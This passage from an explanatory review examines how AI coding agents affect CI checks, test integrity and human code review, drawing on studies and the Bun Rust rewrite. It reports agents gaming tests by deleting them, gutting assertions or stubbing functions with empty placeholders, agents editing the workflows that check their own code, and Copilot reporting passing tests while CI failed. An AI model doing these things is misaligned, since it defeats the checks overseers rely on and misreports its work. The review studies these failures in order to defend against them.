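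Review was slow when it happened. The median reviewed change to both code and infrastructure took 49.8 hours to merge in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M. In AIDev, the median for all such changes, reviewed or not, was 16.6 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the application-only changes they were paired with. Soualhi and Suleiman describe this as a 13-hour delay, but the median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours, so a minority of very slow cases probably accounts for much of the gap. They found no significant delay in MOSAIC-3M.

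The study is observational, so agents and people may have been assigned work that differed in ways the matching couldn't capture. GitHub's interface also failed to supply file lists for 5,004 of Claude Code's pull requests in AIDev, or 94.5% of them, so the AIDev results provide very little evidence about that agent. The agents studied are also now more than a year old.

Soualhi and Suleiman didn't examine whether the edits to workflow files weakened any checks. They argue that a passing result gives no independent assurance once a change has altered the workflow that tests it. This seems too strong for an edit that just updates the compiler version, since the same tests still run. However, the green tick looks the same whether or not an edit weakened the checks, so someone has to read the workflow file to find out. Attackers can also submit changes that make a project's build machines run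 their commands, which security researchers call "poisoned pipeline execution". This is especially dangerous if those machines hold passwords.

### Merging without a pass

Developers can also merge a change that hasn't passed the checks, unless the team requires them to pass. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,337 agent pull requests, made up to August 2025, from public projects with at least 100 stars. In each case, the same developer had assigned the work to the agent and merged the result. The study separated core developers, roughly the most active fifth, from peripheral ones.

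Core developers merged 11.2% of their agents' pull requests with no checks run and 16.5% with a failing result. For peripheral developers, the figures were 19.1% and 20.0%. In one case, Copilot reported that all tests were passing while CI was still failing. After several more rounds, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing.

These figures are rougher than they look. The published categories leave about a fifth of the pull requests unaccounted for, and the researchers' stated rule counts a skipped check as a failure, although GitHub would not block a merge because of one. Some projects may also have no checks for certain changes, such as edits to documentation. Cynthia and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, so we can't tell whether developers are more careless with agents' work than with their own. Still, given these figures, it is hard to assume that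 a merged agent pull request has passed its tests.

### Agents that aim for the pass

AI developers often train coding models on tasks that tests can score. This rewards correct code, but it also rewards anything else that makes the tests pass. Milanese and colleagues note that researchers and Anthropic have seen agents change a test's expected answer or delete the test instead of fixing the code.

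Their own data give some idea of how often the crudest version of this reaches real projects. Among existing tests that agent-supported pull requests modified, 0.79% (458 tests) lost every explicit check, compared with 0.49% (1,658 tests) in human pull requests. The cases were concentrated in a few projects. In most projects agents did this less often than people, but in an estimated 22% they did it more often, and in a handful far more often.

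The 0.79% figure may overstate or understate the rate of cheating. It may include tests whose checks were moved into a helper function, which is harmless, but it leaves out tests whose expected answer was changed to match a bug, as well as anything a developer caught before merging. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more than developers do. The figure does suggest that wholesale gutting of tests is rare in merged Java code, and that a team could reasonably look for it directly.

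### The Bun rewrite

The strongest case for relying on tests comes from a project where agents wrote far more code than anyone could review in the usual way. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate its roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. They might have needed longer, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because the old version keeps gaining features.

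Bun already had an unusually thorough test suite, with about 60,000 tests making more than a million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of Bun, and it tests Bun's behaviour, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. In the first full CI run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new version only when everything passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test. He also checked by hand that the tests were running.

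That last precaution made sense given what had happened earlier. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but left the work undone. He changed the instructions to the AI reviewers that checked each change, and the problem stopped within hours.

The new version still had 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. In one, Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral source, though he describes the failures in detail.

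I think the tests were necessary for the success, because without them Sumner would have had no practical way of knowing whether a million lines of new code behaved like the old code. It also helped that the old code completely described what the new code should do, that the Rust compiler caught whole classes of memory errors, and that two AI reviewers examined each piece of code.

Most agent work lacks these advantages. A new feature has no old version to imitate and no existing tests of its own. Many projects also have much weaker tests. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Dipongkor and colleagues in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added to Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. The Bun rewrite is therefore good evidence that agents can work safely at great speed with a strong, independent test suite, but we can't infer much from it about teams that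 don't have one.

### Keeping the checks independent

The most direct fix is to stop agents from changing the checks without human approval. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects turn off automatic merging for any pull request that touches workflow or infrastructure files, and require approval from a human code owner who didn't write it. They didn't test this, but it would keep an agent from weakening the checks on its own code unreviewed. It would also add little review work, since only about one in eleven agent pull requests in their data touched infrastructure.

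Test files are harder to protect, because good changes often require new or different tests. Bun had a test that fed it 25,000 nested tables and expected an error. The Rust version failed this test because it used less memory and read the tables successfully. A ban on editing tests would also make agents even less likely to update stale ones. It seems better to let agents add tests freely and ask a person to look at any they modify or delete. Milanese and colleagues suggest checking whether a modified test still contains an assertion, the line that compares the result with the expected answer. A simple script could do most of that. CI can also run the main line's copy of the tests against the new code, so that any test the agent has rewritten shows up as a difference.

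None of this helps if the agent writes its own misunderstanding into the new tests, as with the 25p refund. Someone else then has to write the tests, preferably from the requirements and before seeing the code. This would be a change for human teams as well. In the projects that Milanese and colleagues could run, tests from the same pull request covered about three quarters of the new lines that any test covered, whether or not an agent was involved. A second agent could write the independent tests cheaply, but if it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistake.

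A team can hide some tests from the agent so that it can't edit them or tailor its code to them. The patches that METR studied had passed hidden tests, so hiding tests doesn't make them complete. It can also make them unfair, since a hidden test might require an error message that nobody told the agent to use. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines flaws in coding benchmarks, warns that tests written for one change can be too strict for other valid solutions. And if the agent can retry without limit, it can learn a little more about the hidden tests from each failure.

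Hidden tests therefore work best when they check results that any correct solution must produce. The shop could keep a hidden test that buys an item, refunds it through the payment company's test server, and compares the amount returned with the amount paid. This would catch the 25p refund without depending on how the agent wrote the code.

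## Human review when the volume of code rises

A team can buy more computer time for tests more easily than it can get more review time from the few people who understand its payment code. Somebody still has to read that code, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents to a survey sponsored by an AI review vendor named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

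### Review as a queue

Suppose the online shop's developers can review 20 pull requests a day between them, and 16 arrive. Even with a fifth of the team's capacity to spare, a queue forms in busy hours, because pull requests arrive unevenly and some take ten minutes to read while others take all afternoon. Reviewers can't save unused time from quiet hours for busy ones.

The simplest textbook model of a queue gives the average time from submission to the end of the review:

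time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 16 arrivals a day, the average delay is 1 / (20 − 16), or a quarter of a working day, and most of that is waiting. With 18 arrivals it is half a day, and with 19 it is a full day. Increasing arrivals by 19%, from 16 to 19 a day, therefore makes the delay four times as long. With 24 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the team can't keep up and the backlog grows by four pull requests a day. After two working weeks, 40 are waiting.

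The formula assumes that pull requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely, and that the team works like a single reviewer who takes changes in order and reads each one once. It gives a long-run average, which a team that moved from 16 arrivals to 19 could take months to reach. No real team fits these assumptions exactly. A developer who starts five agents at once submits their work in bursts, which makes the wait longer. But it is still generally true that delay grows slowly while a team has spare capacity and very quickly as that capacity runs out.

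If the shop receives 24 pull requests a day and cannot add reviewing time, it has three options. It can let changes wait longer, so more of them will conflict with newer code by the time anyone reads them. It can read less of each change. To get back to a quarter-day delay this way, the team would need the capacity to review 28 pull requests a day, so each review would have to take about 29% less time, at some risk of missing defects. Or its developers can submit less and give up part of what they wanted from the agents.

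### What happened at firms that adopted agents

The best evidence on how companies respond comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity in GitHub, their calendars and the task tracker Jira. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted. The comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on slow steps, such as legal and security approval, that have little to do with a firm's growth. Still, a firm that was about to write more code anyway might have pushed its approval through faster.

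Chen and Stratton have updated the paper more than once, and the sample has changed. The August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and the November update covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. The engineer and author Woodruff (2026) summarises the November results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
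| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code added | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Jira issues resolved | no significant change | 13.7% more (borderline significant) |

A Jira issue counts as resolved once the work is in production, so the last row is a rough measure of finished work. The August data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were taking on bigger issues. They predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that issues had grown. The higher November estimate may reflect better agents, more practice with them or the different set of firms, but in both versions finished work grew far less than code.

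Much of the difference is in review. Woodruff reports that, in the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

A team like the shop's, already using 80% of its capacity, couldn't have absorbed 35.7% more pull requests. It would have received almost 22 a day and fallen further behind every week. The firms' delays grew by only about half, so the firms must have had more slack or found more time for review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review did rise, by 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%.

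People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, and Woodruff argues that a firm therefore can't quickly solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. A new reviewer has to learn the payment form before her approval of a change to it means much.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it without really reading it, and that their software breaks more often as a result. He withdrew both claims after reading the update. Reviews at these firms had become slower and drawn more comments, and bug reports per developer hadn't changed significantly. He now describes review as a working safeguard under heavy load. He also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. Both are serious limitations, but on this evidence the typical firm in the sample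 let reviews take longer.

Chen and Stratton simulated the years to 2031 and found that software output would rise by 57.8% if review stayed at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review sped up as much as coding. The exact figures from a five-year simulation are unreliable, but they give managers a strong reason to want faster review. Woodruff worries that a shorter time to approval could mean either that reviewers understand changes more quickly or that they have stopped trying to understand them.

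### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed individual developers instead of firms. It combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. Many apparent non-users now use AI privately, so the researchers matched each new user with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check on the method.

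The study separates three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return when it is done. Developers usually keep using older tools when they add newer ones, so the headline figures are cumulative.

| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
| --- | --- |
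| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases, which press accounts usually compare, cover different sets of tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% therefore seems to come from autocomplete and interactive agents alone, while the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents.

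Interactive agents alone give a cleaner comparison. They raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The gain still shrinks a great deal, but mostly before a reviewer sees the code. Presumably some of the extra lines never reached a pull request, and others made existing pull requests longer. Review can explain only part of the drop from 65% to 20%, because testing, polishing and deciding what is worth releasing also contribute to it.

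Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The benefit of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low.

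A small calculation shows how tight this limit is. Suppose code and human effort start at 1 and count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for this kind of model is:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the gain has a ceiling whatever the weights, and only increasing or automating human effort can raise it.

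There may also be a bottleneck after release. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. A team that reviewed code twice as fast might just reach the next bottleneck sooner.

### What reviewers say has changed

Activity records can't show whether a slow review was careful or just sat unopened. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at an unnamed large multinational software company where developers have wide access to AI tools.

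Newman first interviewed 24 developers, most chosen because they had commented on the most pull requests in two very large repositories. The team based a survey on the interviews and emailed it to 28,130 randomly chosen developers who had recently commented on code. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, 2,590 gave usable answers, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only those who finished. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing.

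Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared the two periods from memory. The question on keeping up went to everyone in this group. Each of the other questions went to a random part of the sample, and those in the table had roughly 240 to 320 answers each. For each question, the remaining respondents reported no change.

| Experience as a reviewer | More than before AI | Less than before AI |
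| --- | --- | --- |
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews was difficult | 56% | 22% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Evidence of adequate testing was missing | 34% | 34% |
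| The same mistakes appeared across pull requests | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Reviewers at this company also read less than they think they should. Of those asked, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews weren't as thorough as they wanted. One interviewee said that many colleagues approve changes as a formality. Another described an AI's fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed this only after the merge.

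Reviewers' work has also changed. Respondents agreed, by 71% to 14%, that they now concentrate more on matters such as design and intent. AI tools allow this by fixing small errors, but reviewers also have to do it because they can't read everything. They spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem (56% agreed and 15% disagreed). Interviewees said that authors often no longer discuss a design before building it, since an agent can produce a prototype so quickly.

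Reviewers used to save time by reading changes less closely when they came from a colleague whose code usually worked. One interviewee said every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it his colleague wrote or checked. This reduces review capacity even when the number of pull requests stays the same.

Review is also losing some of its benefits beyond finding bugs. Respondents agreed by 62% to 19% that review feels less like mentoring, and one interviewee described himself as a "pass through" to the author's language model. They also agreed, by 56% to 24%, that review is more draining than before. They were divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

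The survey has obvious weaknesses. It covers one company and relies on memory, and developers annoyed about code review may have been more likely to answer. It also contradicts the interviews in places, since interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who ignored their comments, while survey respondents reported less of both. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers, some of whom work on old code that AI handles badly, may see more of these problems. If so, the survey average understates the load on the reviewers a team depends on most.

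### Too many changes or poor drafts

Repeat readings, rather than volume, may be the main cause of the delay. The queue formula assumes that reviewers read each pull request once. If two of the shop's 16 daily pull requests come back for a second reading, the team has 18 readings to do a day, and each takes half a day instead of a quarter. If four come back, it has 20 readings a day and no slack, even though its developers still submit only 16 pull requests.

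Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, argues that drafts are the problem. It reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled after firms adopted agents, while pull request size stayed flat. Chen and Stratton's abstract also reports that a larger share of changes needed revision.

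A longer wait can't settle the question, because second readings take up the same reviewers as new pull requests and delay everybody. The number of requested changes is better evidence, but it could have other causes. Reviewers may have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Some of the extra comments may also have come from AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms in the November version had adopted, although people still wrote most comments.

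The evidence on pull request size is conflicting. Newman's respondents said by a wide margin that oversized pull requests had become more common. But Chen and Stratton's estimates for lines and pull requests imply only about 6% more lines per pull request in either version, and earlier research by Jellyfish found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average. A few very large changes could explain both results, because reviewers would remember them even if they didn't raise a typical firm's average much.

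The reviewers reported that authors more often can't explain their changes and that more of the code is subtly wrong, so the reviewer has to do the thinking that the author skipped. But they also reported that written descriptions have improved and that evidence of testing is no scarcer than before, so "poor drafts" is also too broad a term for the problem.

Reviewers probably face both more pull requests and more reading per pull request, and the two effects multiply. If pull requests rise by a third and each needs a third more reading, the total load rises by 78%. The remedies differ, so a team needs to know which effect is worse in its own case. It could count the rounds of review each pull request goes through. If that number is steady while submissions climb, the team needs more reviewing time or a limit on how many changes each developer can have open at once. If the number is rising,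 extra reviewers will mostly spend their time sending work back, and the team would do better to improve changes before submitting them for review.

### Which remedies reviewers rate as useful

Newman and colleagues asked respondents which of 14 strategies they had used or seen in use, and which two had helped most. The table gives a selection.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Named among the two most helpful |
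| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Ask for review only when the change is ready, with its build passing | 41% | 15% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
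| Block pull requests above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Provide training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The right-hand column favours common strategies, because respondents chose from those they had met. Dividing it by the middle column gives roughly the share of people who named a strategy among those who had met it. That share was about two thirds for self-review and about 70% for explaining intent, but only about a third for extra people or hours. It was highest for training, at over 80%, though someone who had met only two strategies would probably have named both, which could inflate the shares for rare ones. These figures reflect opinions, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has measured whether the strategies improve reviews.

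Still, the preference for self-review and explanations over more reviewers fits the view that the drafts authors submit are a large part of the problem. These strategies return work to the author, who has more reason to do it carefully if a colleague will ask about it. One engineering manager asks his team to run its review agent on every change before opening a pull request, then asks an AI the same questions himself to check whether they did. He also asks authors to submit a plan with each change that explains the design and the reasons for it.

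To manage their attention, 57% of reviewers read selectively within a pull request and 34% set aside more time for review. They rated the two approaches about equally helpful. Selective reading can be sensible if a reviewer skips a renamed variable to concentrate on the code that stores card numbers, but she has to know beforehand where the risks are.

AI might be able to supply the missing review capacity. Newman and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of a mid-sized company whose managers told developers to use AI to double their output. The review load also doubled, and AI review largely replaced human review.

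At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and most of those used it at least half the time. They generally liked it, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% saying it had made them faster. But none of the four measures of AI use and exposure that the researchers tested was linked to less difficulty in keeping up. Respondents who had used AI for review had slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

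This doesn't mean that AI review makes the problem worse. People overloaded with pull requests have the most reason to try it, as one interviewee did when he realised that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. Nearly everyone at the company also sees AI comments on the changes they review, so the survey had no real comparison group of people who don't. AI may have made each review faster, but the number of reviews may have risen by enough to outweigh the time saved. AI review also creates some work, since 28% of respondents said that its comments were difficult or slow to verify at least half of the time.

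Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors go through rounds of AI review before a human reviewer is assigned to the change. The author then has to deal with the AI's false alarms, and may learn something about the code in the process. A reviewer running the same tool can find the same errors, but the checking then stays in the review queue, which was already too long.

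## Reviewer fatigue and automation bias

At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers took longer and commented more after their colleagues adopted coding agents. We can't infer from this whether they caught more or fewer faults, because a reviewer can spend a long time on a change and still miss a serious fault.

### How attention fails

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has separate names for several ways in which a competent person can miss a fault.

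Fatigue is a loss of performance after sustained effort. At the online shop, a reviewer on her fortieth pull request of the day reads every line of the refund code but no longer works out what it would do with a £25 refund. She would review a colleague's code just as badly at that point, and she would do better the next morning.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. A reviewer might approve code that issues refunds because an AI reviewer wrongly called it safe. Or the AI might comment only on a badly named variable, so she thinks about the name and never checks the refund amount.

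Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has usually worked. After fifty correct changes from the same agent, the reviewer skims the fifty-first. Developers who approve an agent's permission prompts all day could start skimming those too.

Trusting an agent is sometimes reasonable. *Plausible Is Not Enough* draws on Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) distinction between misusing automation, by relying on it too much, and disusing it, by rejecting it when it works. If an agent's changes contain fewer faults than they used to, it may be sensible to read them less closely. Researchers therefore can't prove complacency from faster approvals and fewer comments alone; they also need to know how many faults there were to find.

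### What lost attention costs

As an invented example, suppose a team merges whatever its reviewers don't stop. It receives 100 changes a week, 10% of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones, so three get merged. The team then adopts agents and receives 300 changes a week, still 10% faulty. If its reviewers still caught 70% of the faulty changes, the higher volume alone would raise the number merged to nine. But the reviewers are now hurried and catch only half, so fifteen get merged.

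| Changes per week | Escapes if reviewers catch 70% | Escapes if reviewers catch 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 300 | 9 | 15 |

Twelve more defects escape review each week. The extra volume alone would have added six, and less careful reviewing alone would have added two. The other four occur only when both happen, because reviewers also read the 200 extra changes less carefully.

Reviewers would let six fewer faults through each week if they regained their earlier attention at the new volume, and ten fewer if the volume returned to 100 changes but their attention did not recover. To get back to three escapes through attention alone, they would have to catch 90% of faults, which is more than they caught with a third of the work. The team could also get there by submitting better changes. If only 2% of the 300 changes were faulty, three would escape even with reviewers catching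 half.

### When an AI has commented first

The most direct evidence of automation bias in code review comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They recruited 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience, 28 of them working professionals. They planted 48 problems in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Most made the code harder to maintain, and roughly a quarter to a third were functional bugs.

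The developers completed 72 reviews, divided equally between three conditions: reviewing the code unaided, starting from a review by GPT-4, and starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but they told participants that it was generated automatically.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked unaided. GPT-4's reviews had identified 42% on average, so the developers added little to them. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers.

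The GPT-4 group did report more problems in total, an average of 11.8 per review compared with 7.7. But two outside developers rated the additional problems from GPT-4 as less severe than the planted ones. Starting from a GPT-4 review also didn't save time or make reviewers more confident.

The detection result is imprecise: given the published standard error, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. The programs were also short and self-contained, unlike most changes to a large product. And GPT-4 is several generations old, so we can't infer from its 42% what a current AI reviewer would find.

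AI comments may well continue to steer reviewers' attention with models newer than GPT-4, because the effect comes from how people behave. This does no harm where the AI is right. Developers who received the complete list of planted problems typically reported 100% of them, although checking the comments took as long as an unaided review. The danger is that reviewers who follow the AI's comments are less likely to look elsewhere, so they may miss problems it leaves out.

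### Labelling code as AI-written

In surveys, reviewers report being more cautious when they know an AI wrote the code, the opposite of what automation bias might lead them to do. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. Experiments that change only the authorship label on identical code find much smaller effects, or none.

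In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code in October and November 2025. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message said the author had used AI and whether the author appeared junior or very senior.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. They did rate identical code lower when it was labeled as a junior author's. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write their own code. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gai and colleagues, conducted at a Chinese technology company, in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI rated engineers who used it as less competent.

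The study reports ratings and comment counts for code with planted bugs, but not how many of the bugs participants found. Some participants left no comments on this code, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. They also did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI label, and overlooking it would have hidden any effect.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

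Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages but was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, so they seem to have mistaken spending longer on it for reading it in more detail.

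Khojah and colleagues also planted faults, but deliberately did not score whether participants found them. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more of the bugs, so the extra time may have helped participants find faults. File order made no clear difference to how long people looked, but a one-hour session is too short to show much about a day of reviewing.

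*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) is the largest recent experiment to measure mistakes. Its 385 participants each decided whether to accept a suggested code edit, which was either right or wrong and was labeled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Participants accepted wrong edits more often when the code was more complex, and there was no statistical evidence that this depended on the label.

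These results suggest labelling a pull request as AI-written won't reliably make reviewers better at finding its faults. They also give teams more reason to worry about complicated changes than about the AI label. But complacency develops over weeks of mostly good experience, and participants who see a few changes in one session, knowing researchers are watching, have little chance to become complacent.

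### Reviewers who see many agent changes

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such a change in AIDev's reviews from January to July 2025. They compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The sample contained 11,429 reviews.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
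| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

(Many GitHub reviews contain only comments, so the first two rows don't add up to 100%.) Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. About half of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

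General fatigue is a poor explanation for the rise in approvals of AI pull requests, because tired reviewers should become careless with everybody's code, and approval rates for human pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. That leaves complacency or justified trust. Yu and colleagues favour complacency, which they call habituation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems will also comment less and approve more.

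The agents also received updates during 2025, and developers may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and that the rise in approvals would be rational if quality improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the effect remained after adjusting for the size of each change, but it also used AIDev, so it isn't independent confirmation.

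Agarwal and colleagues point out that their own finding points in the opposite direction, since the share of agent pull requests merged with no human review fell sharply by early 2026. Both trends could be real, because their finding concerns whether anybody reviewed a change, while the other concerns what regular reviewers did after opening it. A project could start reviewing every agent pull request while each review became shallower.

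### Strict reviews and unread merges

Reviewers merged a smaller share of agents' security changes than of people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human code, which also suggests strictness. Yet projects merge many agent changes with no recorded review. It's hard to see how the same reviewers could be both too strict and too lax.

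These figures differ partly because they describe different pull requests. A count of discussion rounds mostly reflects changes that somebody chose to discuss. Someone may also have read some of the changes counted as "unread". *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), for example, classes every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a reviewer approved it silently. It also doesn't adjust for size, complexity or project workflow.

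Who submits the change explains more. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who often work on the project. They can often merge the change alone, whereas an outsider submitting a security fix has to persuade someone who has never seen it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Soualhi and Suleiman found a gap in review even among outside contributors.

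Merging practices also vary a lot between projects. Farrag cites research by Russo on how smoothly pull requests were merged. Differences between projects accounted for more of the variation among agent-written pull requests than among others, even after adjusting for the size and age of the code. Farrag also cites research by Bhavnagri in which more popular projects merged agents' changes less often. An average over all projects can therefore combine a widely used library with strict maintainers and a small tool whose developer merges everything.

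Agents' security changes drew more comments than their other work, which fits the idea that reviewers respond to perceived risk. The idea fits less well for edits to the files that control automated checks. These can be just as dangerous, but Soualhi and Suleiman found no consistent sign that projects reviewed them more often than ordinary code. Reviewers may respond to risks they recognise, such as a change to the login page, and overlook a workflow file that looks like routine maintenance.

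Differences in submitters and projects probably explain much of the contradiction, though none of these studies tested all the explanations together. Rabbi and colleagues' scans of merged and rejected security changes also suggest that reviewing strictly is different from noticing faults.

### Losing the skill that review needs

The effects discussed so far change only the reviewer's attention, but Agarwal and colleagues describe how shallow review could also reduce her ability.

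Agents produce more code, so reviewers read each change less closely. A reviewer who skims learns less about how the code works and gets less practice at spotting subtle bugs. She also writes less code, and gets less useful criticism because her colleagues are skimming too. This makes the next change harder for her to judge, so she is more likely to skim it or accept the agent's explanation. At the shop, this could leave nobody on the payments team knowing whether a refund amount should be in pounds or pence.

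Agarwal and colleagues built their theory from opinion. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and used an AI model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then worked out by hand how the claims fitted together. They describe the result as a proposed theory that others should test, and warn that their sources over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell. They also warn that AI may have written some of the posts.

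Reviewers themselves provide a little supporting evidence. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. But this measures how much people think they learn, not whether they have become worse at finding bugs.

The loop also isn't inevitable. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sources say that reviewing agents' code has made them better at spotting subtle bugs, and the theory accounts for this effect, since sceptical reviewers read more closely. The outcome depends on whether people keep reading carefully. A direct test would give the same reviewers new code with known faults every few months and compare those who mostly supervise agents with those who still write much of their own code.

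### Countermeasures

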